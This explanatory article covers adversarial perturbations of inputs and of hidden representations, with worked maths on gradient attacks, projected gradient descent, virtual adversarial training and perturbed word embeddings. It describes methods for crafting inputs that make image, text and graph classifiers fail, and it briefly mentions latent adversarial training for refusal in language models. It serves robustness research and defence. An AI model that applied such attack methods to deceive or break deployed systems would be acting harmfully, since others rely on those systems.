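# Adversarial perturbations of intermediate representations as a proxy for robustness to real inputs

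## What does it mean to perturb a representation rather than an input?

An adversarial perturbation of an intermediate representation is a small, deliberately harmful change to a vector (a list of numbers) inside a machine learning model. A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, an image or a graph of who is linked to whom, into a vector. Each layer then computes a new vector from the previous one, until the network produces a prediction. Any vector that one layer passes to the next is an intermediate representation. An outside attacker can normally change only the input, but researchers who study how models fail often change an intermediate representation instead, because the most damaging change is far easier to find there.

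Perturbing a representation directly is convenient, but the altered vector may be one that no sentence, graph or image would produce, so a model's resistance to such changes is at best a proxy for its resistance to real attacks. How good a proxy it is depends on details that take some notation to state, most of it from earlier work on images.

### Adversarial examples and gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The photograph looked the same to a person, but the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a different answer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues,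 2025) still counts adversarial attacks among the major vulnerabilities of frontier AI systems.

Finding such a pattern takes a loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that is large when the model's prediction is wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. An attacker then uses the gradient to change the input so that the loss rises. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. With a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, they made one network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits.

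They argue that this works so well because many small changes add up. If a unit sums *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε*mn*. With thousands of inputs, the total changes a lot even though each input changes little. Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect because its upward and downward changes mostly cancel.

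An attack also needs a size limit, or the attacker could swap in another picture. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the largest change to any one pixel. Researchers who perturb intermediate representations more often limit the perturbation's L2 norm, which is its length as a vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) has length 5. The largest permitted length is the perturbation radius, written ε.

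### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbations chosen to raise its current loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *S* for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the δ in *S* that maximises the loss *L*. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. If the true inner maximum is small for a given input, the loss on that input stays small under every permitted perturbation, which is a stronger guarantee than resistance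 to a list of known attacks.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, moves the perturbation back inside the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to miss a point with much higher loss, though it does not prove that none exists. A less thorough search can fail badly. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, tested an image classifier trained against a single-step attack. It classified 79.86% of images correctly under that kind of attack, but only 0.12% under twenty steps of PGD.

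Some methods replace the loss with a measure of how far the prediction moves. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities *p* and *q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive, and after a perturbation it gives 60%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one is about 0.23, while swapping the two predictions gives 0.31. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a researcher can compute it for unlabelled text.

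### The two worst cases side by side

Cut the model at some layer. Let *h*, the encoder, be everything up to the cut, and let *g*, the remainder, be everything after it. The encoder turns the input *x* into the intermediate representation *h*(*x*), and the model's output is *g*(*h*(*x*)). Write *A*(*x*) for the inputs that an attacker could substitute for *x*, such as the same sentence with a few synonyms swapped. The worst input-space attack, the kind an outsider could carry out, solves

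$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(g(h(x')),\, y\big)$$

and the worst representation-space attack solves

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+r),\, y\big).$$

In the first problem the change passes through the encoder, while in the second *r* is added to the encoder's output and can point in any direction. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compare the two training objectives in much this way in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, and note that the outputs of a network's layers do not usually cover the whole space they map into. Some vectors *h*(*x*) + *r* therefore lie outside the reachable set, which is the set of representations that permitted changes to the input can produce.

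A simple case from Gupta and colleagues shows how the worst perturbation can be easier to find for a representation than for an input. Suppose *g* only multiplies the representation by a fixed list of weights *w* and adds up the results. The vector *r* of length ε that raises the output most points in the direction of *w*, and it raises the output by ε times the length of *w*. If *w* is (3, 4) and ε is 1, then *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and the output rises by 5. Finding *r* requires no search, whereas an input-space attack on the same model has to find the permitted input whose representation lies furthest along *w*, and *h* may be a hundred layers deep.

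The radius ε also means something different in the two settings. Pixels have a natural scale, so a step of 0.007 is easy to relate to an image file. Hidden activations, the numbers computed by a network's inner layers, have no natural scale, and training can change their size. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed the hidden layers of networks whose activations had no upper limit, the activations grew so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. Researchers now usually normalise the representation or the distance, but the same radius still may not be comparable between models.

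### Why the search is easier inside the model

For images, perturbing a representation is only modestly more convenient than perturbing the input, because pixel values are nearly continuous and gradients work on them directly. The gain is larger for text and graphs, whose inputs are discrete. A language model receives each word as an entry in a fixed vocabulary, in effect a long vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) points out that such vectors don't allow infinitesimal changes, so one can't, for example, move a thousandth of the way from "good" to "great" and still have a word.

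The remaining option is to try combinations of substitutes, but there are too many. If a text has *n* words and each has *S* possible substitutes, there are (*S* + 1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions, by the count in *Expanding Scope* (2023), a paper on attacks against Chinese language models. For a sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each, that is 6²⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A computer that ran the model on a million versions a second would need more than a century to test them all. Longer texts have far more versions. Among the film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions and the largest count was 10²⁷¹. A shortcut that always works is also unlikely. Finding the best combination is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, according to *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications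 to Text Classification* (2018), which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

Graphs raise the same difficulty. A graph is a set of nodes, such as users or web pages, joined in pairs by edges, and a structure attack adds or removes edges or nodes. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs that an edge could join, so an attacker who is allowed to change five of them has about 2.6 × 10²⁶ options. The attacker can treat each edge as a number between 0 and 1 and take the gradient, as *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) does for one of its attacks. But the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and adding or removing an edge is a large change. *EvA* (2025), a paper on evolutionary attacks against graph models, explains that such a change can raise the loss where the gradient predicts a fall. The gradient also scores each edge separately, so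 it doesn't capture the combined effect of changing several.

None of this protects a model in practice, because attackers use greedy searches, genetic algorithms and other shortcuts that often find a damaging input without finding the worst one. It is mostly a problem for the defender, who has to repeat the search for every example at every step of adversarial training. In a continuous representation, one backward pass gives a usable direction, and a few more improve on it. The closer the cut is to the output, the simpler the remainder *g* becomes. For this reason, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, cut their image models just before the final layer. The corresponding problem in input space is NP-hard for common kinds of network.

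### From one perturbation to a distribution

So far the adversary has picked a single worst vector. It can also pick an adversarial distribution: a probability distribution over perturbed vectors, chosen to make the expected loss high. Dong and colleagues built their training method, adversarial distributional training, on this idea. It works on inputs, and the perturbations δ are changes to pixels. For each image the inner problem is

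$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

where *f* is the whole model and *p* ranges over distributions that stay inside the permitted set. The second term is there for a reason. An average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it, so without that term the best *p* would put all its weight on the single worst δ, and the method would collapse back into ordinary adversarial training. The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how spread out the distribution is, and the constant λ sets how much the spread counts. The single worst perturbation is thus the limiting case of an adversarial distribution.

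Training against a distribution of perturbations helped a little. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Dong and colleagues trained with the most direct version of their method stayed correct under every attack they tried on 50.56% of test images, compared with 48.26% for a network trained on PGD alone. Both networks classified just under 87% of unaltered images correctly.

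The idea carries over to intermediate representations if one replaces *f*(*x* + δ) with *g*(*h*(*x*) + *r*). Mehra and colleagues do something close to this, but use one distribution for the whole dataset instead of one per example. They limit how far the representations may move on average, so the adversary can move a few vulnerable points a long way and leave the rest alone. The worst case can therefore be worse than under an attack that limits every point to the same radius.

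### Three uses of the device

Researchers perturb representations for three different purposes, and what counts as success differs between them.

The oldest purpose is regularisation, which means discouraging a model from fitting the accidents of its training data so that it does better on new data. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this effect with perturbed inputs, when adversarial training cut a network's error on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Miyato and colleagues moved the perturbation to word embeddings, the learned vectors that stand for words. They offered the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence, because the perturbed vectors matched no word and an attacker would presumably have no access to the embedding layer. Since a regulariser is judged by accuracy on clean data, it hardly matters whether a real input could produce the perturbed vector.

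A defence has to pass a harder test, because the attacks it will face come through the input. Casper and colleagues use latent adversarial training, which is adversarial training with the perturbations applied to hidden activations. They hope that failures which are hard to trigger from the input are easier to trigger from within, so that training can remove them before anyone finds an input that triggers them. They say they are not worried about an attacker who can reach the activations. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they tested against 18 kinds of attack left out of training. They scored each method by the area under its curve of clean against robust accuracy, and the improvement from latent adversarial training was 68% greater than from adversarial training on pixels. On a text-classification task, the advantage was only 1.1%. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation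 of Refusal* (2025) describes later versions for language models, which aim the perturbation at particular harmful behaviours.

The third use is to measure how fragile a model is by attacking its representations and seeing how much damage results. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that image classifiers made robust to input perturbations by adversarial training were still highly vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden layers. Such measurements can be too pessimistic, since some of the damage may come from vectors that no image would produce. Mehra and colleagues checked for this on rotated handwritten digits by computing the worst-case loss over all nearby representations and then over only those that some input could generate, and the two losses were very close.

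## How does virtual adversarial training find the worst perturbation?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a model to keep its own prediction stable when an adversary perturbs the input. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), by most of the same group, extended it. Both papers perturb raw inputs, mainly the pixels of small images, so an outsider could in principle feed the perturbed input to the model. Later researchers applied the search method, almost unchanged, to the model's intermediate representations.

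### A penalty that needs no labels

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss on the correct label, so it can't use unlabelled data. VAT replaces the correct label with a "virtual" one: the list of class probabilities that the model currently gives for the clean input. Write *p*θ(*x*) for that list. A perturbation *r* then causes a divergence of

$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+r)\big)$$

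and the local distributional smoothness (LDS) at *x* is the largest divergence within the perturbation radius:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x) = \max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D(r).$$

A large LDS means that the model is not smooth around *x*, despite the name. The 2015 definition had a minus sign, which the 2017 paper dropped. Training minimises the usual loss on the labelled examples plus α times the average LDS over all examples, labelled or not. In their benchmark experiments, Miyato and colleagues left α at 1 and tuned only ε.

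The virtual label can be wrong. Miyato and colleagues argue that the model's prediction should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. With few labels, the penalty enforces only consistency, which can spread a wrong label to neighbouring points as easily as a right one. Still, the method worked well in a demonstration with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the classifier gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the LDS was very high along the boundary between the two predictions. Training then pushed the boundary out of the clusters.

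### From a flat gradient to an eigenvector

With a labelled loss, the gradient at the clean input points in a harmful direction, but the gradient of *D* gives no direction there. *D* is smooth and never negative, and it is zero at *r* = 0 because the two predictions are then identical. So *r* = 0 is a minimum, and the gradient there is zero.

The next term in the Taylor expansion does tell directions apart:

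$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *D* at *r* = 0, which describes how steeply *D* curves upwards in each direction. An eigenvector of *H* is a vector that *H* stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A perturbation of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ causes a divergence of about ½ε²λ. Of all directions, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, gives the largest divergence. If *u* is that eigenvector, scaled to length 1, the worst perturbation is approximately ε*u* and the LDS is approximately ½ε²λ₁.

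Computing *u* directly is too slow. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so *H* has about 9.4 million entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of values. VAT instead uses power iteration, which starts with a random vector *d* of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by *H* and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of *d* along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the component along *u* comes to dominate. This fails only if the initial *d* is exactly perpendicular to *u*.

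The product *Hd* doesn't require *H* itself. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as *r* moves, so for a tiny step ξ

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The second gradient is zero and rescaling removes the division by ξ, so only one ordinary gradient is left, taken at a point very close to the clean input. The 2017 experiments used ξ = 10⁻⁶.

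### The algorithm and its cost

For each input *x*, one training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the prediction *p*θ(*x*) and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random vector *d* of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient of *D* at ξ*d* by backpropagation and rescale it to length 1. This is the new *d*. Do this *K* times.
4. Set *r* = ε*d*.
5. Compute the divergence between *p*θ(*x*) and *p*θ(*x* + *r*), and change the parameters to reduce it along with the labelled loss.

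Step 5 keeps the clean prediction fixed, so it pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one and not the reverse. It also treats *r* as constant, although *r* depends on the parameters. Miyato and colleagues tried including that dependence in 2015, but its gradient was so volatile that the regularisation stopped working.

Each update takes *K* + 2 backward passes: *K* for the search, one for the penalty and one for the labelled loss. With *K* = 1, it takes three, compared with one for ordinary training. A search with 20 gradient steps would need 22.

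One iteration is usually enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with *K* = 1, 2 and 4 iterations. They infer that the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, was much larger than the second in their networks, and warn that other models and datasets may need more iterations.

The structure of *H* explains part of this. As *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out, *H* is the Fisher information matrix of the input, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a distribution responds to small changes. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) proves that the rank of this matrix is at most the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most 10 of the 3,072 independent directions therefore affect the prediction to second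 order. Multiplying a vector by *H* once removes its components in all the other directions. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, reused the search to train image generators and found that one iteration was both sufficient and necessary in practice.

The low rank also makes the iteration unnecessary. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, compute *u* from a small matrix with one row and one column per class. This gives the leading eigenvector exactly but needs one gradient per class, whereas one power iteration needs a single gradient.

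### A worked example

Take a logistic model with two inputs and two classes. It gives the first class a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

with weights *w* = (3, 4). Suppose that the model is undecided about some input, so that *p* = 0.5, and let ε = 0.1. For this model the Hessian has a simple form:

$$H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top} = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}9 & 12\\ 12 & 16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.25 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

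If the random start is *d* = (1, 0), then *Hd* is (2.25, 3), which has length 3.75. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0.6, 0.8), the direction of *w*. One iteration finds the exact direction because this *H* has rank one. The worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08). The largest eigenvalue is 6.25, so the estimated divergence is ½ × 0.01 × 6.25, or about 0.031. The true divergence, as the probability moves from 0.5 to 0.622, is also about 0.031.

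Miyato and colleagues (2015) give the general formula for this model's penalty as ½*p*(1 − *p*)ε²‖*w*‖². The penalty is only 0.011 at *p* = 0.9 and is largest at *p* = 0.5, where the model is least certain, so training pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

Random noise of the same length changes the prediction much less, because only the part of the noise along *w* has an effect. For a random direction in *I* dimensions, the square of that part averages 1/*I* of the squared length, so the average second-order divergence is 1/*I* of the maximum. With two inputs, that is half, or 0.016. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and weights of the same overall length, it would be 0.00004, and the noise would have to be 28 times as long to match the worst perturbation.

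### Random starts and random perturbation training

The search starts from a random vector, so it defines a distribution over perturbations of length ε, and *K* controls how concentrated that distribution is. With *K* = 0 there is no search, and every direction is equally likely. Miyato and colleagues call this random perturbation training and use it as their baseline. As *K* grows, the distribution concentrates on two points, ε*u* and −ε*u*, and the random start affects only which of the two the search returns. Dong and colleagues chose their adversarial distribution to maximise an expected loss, whereas this one is spread out only because the search stops before it converges.

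The two methods penalise different properties of *H*. To second order, the average penalties are

$$\text{random: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_I}{I} \qquad\qquad \text{VAT, large } K\text{: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1.$$

Suppose one model has eigenvalues 6, 0 and 0 around some input, and another has 2, 2 and 2. Random perturbation training penalises them equally. VAT penalises the first three times as much, because a small change to the input in one direction alters that model's output a lot.

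VAT's training signal is also less noisy, because its perturbations vary less from one draw to the next. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the gradient of the random penalty had up to three times as much relative noise as VAT's. To test whether this explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged the random penalty over nine perturbations per update, which should cut the gradient noise by a factor of three, and used the best value of α. The random penalty still did worse than VAT with a single perturbation and α = 1, so most of VAT's advantage seems to come from choosing the worst direction.

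### Accuracy on unaltered images

The 2017 paper reports these test errors on unaltered images, with ε tuned separately for each method:

| Task | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 1,000 labels | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Without either penalty, the MNIST network had an error rate of 1.11%. Adversarial training with the true labels and the same kind of length limit reached 0.71%, so using virtual labels did not increase the error rate. The gap between random and adversarial perturbations was widest with the fewest labels, 100 digits, where random perturbations gave an error rate of 6.81% and adversarial ones 1.36%.

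These results were strong for their time, and they held up when *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) re-implemented several methods in one shared codebase. With the same numbers of labels, VAT reached an error of 13.86% on CIFAR-10 and 5.63% on SVHN, compared with 20.26% and 12.83% for training on the labelled images alone. VAT had the lowest error of the four basic methods on both datasets, although its lead on SVHN was only 0.02 points.

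### What the experiments show about robustness

All of those figures measure VAT as a regulariser. The 2017 paper has one direct test of robustness. Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, and used each to generate perturbed images by the search described above. Then they had both networks classify both sets. At a radius of around 1, where the images were badly corrupted but still more or less recognisable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes, including on images perturbed to fool the other network. (They had whitened the images first, a transformation that removes correlations between pixels, so this radius isn't comparable with a limit on pixel values.)

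This is a weak test, because the attack is the same quick search that the network trained against. Dong and colleagues found that an image classifier can do well against a single-step attack and fail against one with twenty steps. The search also can't determine which sign of the perturbation is worse, because *H* predicts the same divergence for *u* and −*u*. Take a logistic model that gives the correct class a probability of 99.995% and whose weight vector has length 200. A perturbation of length 0.1 against the weights flips the prediction to 99.995% for the wrong class, with a divergence of about 10. The same step along the weights raises the probability of the correct class, and the divergence is below 0.001. The second-order formula predicts 0.009 for both. VAT's search picks one of the two at random, so as an attack it would miss the flip half the time, whereas an attacker who knows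 the correct label would always choose the harmful direction.

This matters less in training, because the harmful side turns up often enough for the model to learn from it. But a more thorough search still produces a more robust model. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) trained image classifiers with VAT's loss but searched with many steps of projected gradient descent. Under a 20-step attack, accuracy was higher than with an adapted version of VAT by 6.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN. It was higher than with adversarial training on the labelled images alone by 12.9 and 16.9 points, respectively. By subtraction, adapted VAT beat that baseline by about 6.5 and 15.3 points, so the label-free penalty does improve robustness when labels are few.

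*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found less benefit from VAT. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to the full set of 50,000 labelled ones, adapted VAT gave only a limited improvement over robust training on the labelled images. Labelling the extra images with a first model and then training adversarially on those labels gave 3 to 6 points more. VAT may have helped less because these experiments started with ten times as many labels.

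Both of those studies changed VAT to suit the task. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda, Miyato and colleagues, 2019) compared unmodified VAT with a new method that trains against a worst-case shift of the whole data distribution. When the networks were attacked with projected gradient descent, VAT did better than the new method on MNIST, worse on SVHN and about equally well on CIFAR-10.

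*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging λ₁, the local curvature, over a dataset to measure a model's robustness without running any attack. The paper reports a strong correlation between this average and vulnerability to attacks, but its results for four CIFAR-10 classifiers are mixed. The network with by far the smallest average, 0.09, was also the hardest to attack, and a 20-step attack succeeded on 55.95% of images. A vision transformer had the next smallest average, 0.61, but the attack succeeded on 96.97% of images, the highest rate of the four. The network with the largest average, 2.18, had the second-highest rate, 94.81%.

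### Moving the search to a hidden layer

Nothing in the derivation requires *x* to be an image. With the model cut into an encoder *h* and a remainder *g*, the divergence becomes

$$D(r)=\mathrm{KL}\big(g(h(x))\,\|\,g(h(x)+r)\big)$$

and the same five steps find the worst *r*. The search becomes slightly cheaper, because its backward pass can stop at the cut. The limit on the rank still holds, so in a wide hidden layer, too, only a few directions affect the prediction to second order.

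*Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks For Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) is an early example that adds virtual adversarial perturbations to the activations of every layer in one version of its ladder networks. Ladder networks learn partly by reconstructing their own activations after noise has corrupted them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had already applied the search for the worst perturbation to word embeddings in 2016, and others later applied it to graph networks.

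## Why did Miyato and colleagues perturb word embeddings?

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) wanted to use virtual adversarial training on text, where unlabelled examples are plentiful. The search for the worst perturbation relies on small changes, but words are represented by one-hot vectors (a single 1 and zeros everywhere else), which don't allow them. Any two of these vectors are exactly √2 apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "umbrella". For a single word, a perturbation radius therefore permits either every substitution or none, depending on whether it reaches √2.

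They solved this by perturbing the word's embedding, which the classifier looks up first. An embedding can move by any amount in any direction, and the distance between two embeddings is meaningful once the model has learned from text. Miyato and colleagues therefore pretrained their network to predict the next word in both labelled and unlabelled texts. On their poster for the paper, they explain that this step is important because one can then interpret a perturbed embedding as a perturbation of "semantics".

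### The classifier and its two losses

The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads words one at a time and updates a vector of 1,024 numbers after each one. After the last word, a small hidden layer and an output layer turn that vector into class probabilities.

To define a perturbation of a whole text, Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings of its words end to end into one long vector *s*. Their main dataset was IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The average review has 239 words and each embedding has 256 entries, so *s* has about 61,000 entries. The adversarial perturbation is a single gradient step on *s*:

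$$r_{\text{adv}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s\big[-\log p(y \mid s, \theta)\big]$$

The radius ε limits the length of the perturbation for the whole text. The words share this limit, and those with the largest gradients move furthest. A word that occurs twice has two copies in *s*, which can move in different directions.

Adversarial training then adds the average loss on the perturbed texts to the ordinary loss, over the *N* labelled examples:

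$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n},\, \theta\big)$$

The virtual adversarial version applies VAT's one-step search and KL penalty to *s*, and averages the penalty over labelled and unlabelled texts alike.

### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Training can reduce a model's adversarial loss without making the model more stable in a useful sense, by enlarging the embeddings until a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. This happened with the hidden activations that Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed. Suppose an embedding entry of 2 is multiplied by a weight of 3 in the next layer, contributing 6. A perturbation of 1 adds 3. If training makes the entry 100 times larger and the weight 100 times smaller, the contribution is still 6, but the same perturbation adds only 0.03.

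To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues replace each embedding *v*ₖ with a normalised one:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\big(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the frequency of word *j* in the training texts, and the calculation treats each entry of the vector separately. Weighting by frequency gives each entry mean 0 and variance 1 across running text. Without the weights, the many rare words in the vocabulary would largely determine the scale. Normalisation didn't improve accuracy by itself. Without adversarial loss, the error on IMDB was 7.33% with raw embeddings and 7.39% with normalised ones.

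A fixed scale also lets us judge how large a perturbation is. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, point out that the expected squared length of a normalised *s* equals its number of entries. For an average IMDB review, *s* therefore has a length of about 247. Miyato and colleagues found that ε = 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well on IMDB. Yasunaga and colleagues used a larger ε for longer sentences, and their best settings were 1% or 5% of the length of *s*, depending on the language.

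Later researchers handled scale in different ways. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) dropped the normalisation in *FreeLB*, while *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) sets each word's perturbation radius in proportion to the length of its embedding. *TAVAT* (2020) adds a separate limit for each word, which is looser for words with larger gradients. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) returned to normalisation in *DeBERTa* after finding that embedding lengths vary more in models with billions of parameters, which made adversarial training unstable. They perturbed normalised embeddings in their largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and report that this substantially improved its performance. Scale still matters in recent theory. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, relate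 robustness to the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

### Results on unaltered text

The IMDB experiment used 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing. The baseline had the same pretraining and the same embedding dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly sets some values to zero. Miyato and colleagues tuned the dropout rate and ε for each method on held-out reviews.

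| Training method | Test error on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random perturbation, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random perturbation, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial together | 6.09% |

Virtual adversarial training made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Random perturbations with unlabelled reviews accounted for 0.61 percentage points of the drop in error, and choosing the worst direction instead of a random one accounted for the other 0.87.

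As with images, random noise is weaker because very little of it lies along the gradient. When *s* has 61,000 entries, the part along the gradient is typically about 1/247 of the noise's length.

Unlabelled reviews also helped to prevent overfitting. With plain adversarial training, which uses only the labelled reviews, the model eventually overfitted even in resisting perturbations, and its adversarial loss on the test reviews began to rise. Virtual adversarial training, which also uses the unlabelled reviews, kept that loss low.

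The gains were smaller on three other datasets. Virtual adversarial training cut the error rate from 6.24% to 5.54% on Elec (reviews of electronic products), from 7.40% to 7.05% on RCV1 (news articles sorted by topic) and from 0.90% to 0.76% on DBpedia (Wikipedia pages sorted by category).

On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from a baseline of 17.9% to 19.1%. Adversarial training with labels lowered it to 16.8%, and the two losses together gave 16.6%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled sentences were too few and too short, at 20 words on average, so the virtual adversarial loss on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the labelled ones and made the model's predictions stable at the expense of accuracy. They add in their poster that this would spread wrong labels.

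A shortage of labels can't fully explain why virtual adversarial training failed on Rotten Tomatoes, which has about 4,800 labelled sentences per class. The method helped on RCV1, which has fewer than 300 labelled articles per class. The unlabelled texts may also have contributed, since they were Amazon reviews rather than snippets from film critics. But when Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) re-implemented the method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, using unlabelled reviews from the same source, their error fell from 17.36% to 14.26%. The problem was therefore probably in the details of the original training run.

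### How "good" and "bad" moved apart

Adversarial training changes the embeddings as well as the layers above them. A model that learns to predict the next word gives similar embeddings to words that can appear in the same contexts, and "good" and "bad" can appear in nearly all the same contexts. In the baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but it fell to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. With both methods, "good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Random perturbations had little effect, and "bad" stayed among the ten nearest neighbours of "good".

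Miyato and colleagues measured how close words were by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The distance between "good" and "bad" rose from 0.361 in the baseline to 0.464 after virtual adversarial training, an increase in angle from about 50 degrees to about 58. The words nearest to "great" moved closer to it, except for the weaker word "good", which dropped from third nearest to 15th.

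If a small perturbation could turn "good" into "bad", the classifier could not be both accurate and stable. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* makes this point precisely for a model that predicts words. If one word's vector lies within the perturbation radius of another's, the model cannot reliably choose between the two words, so training has to separate their vectors.

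The task determines which words separate. When Yasunaga and colleagues trained a model to label parts of speech, embeddings of words with the same part of speech moved slightly closer together. Their average cosine similarity rose from 0.422 to 0.436 as the radius grew to 10% of the length of *s*. It then fell to 0.429 at 50%, presumably because such large perturbations change what a word means.

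### A regulariser and not a defence

Miyato and colleagues state that their training strategy is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

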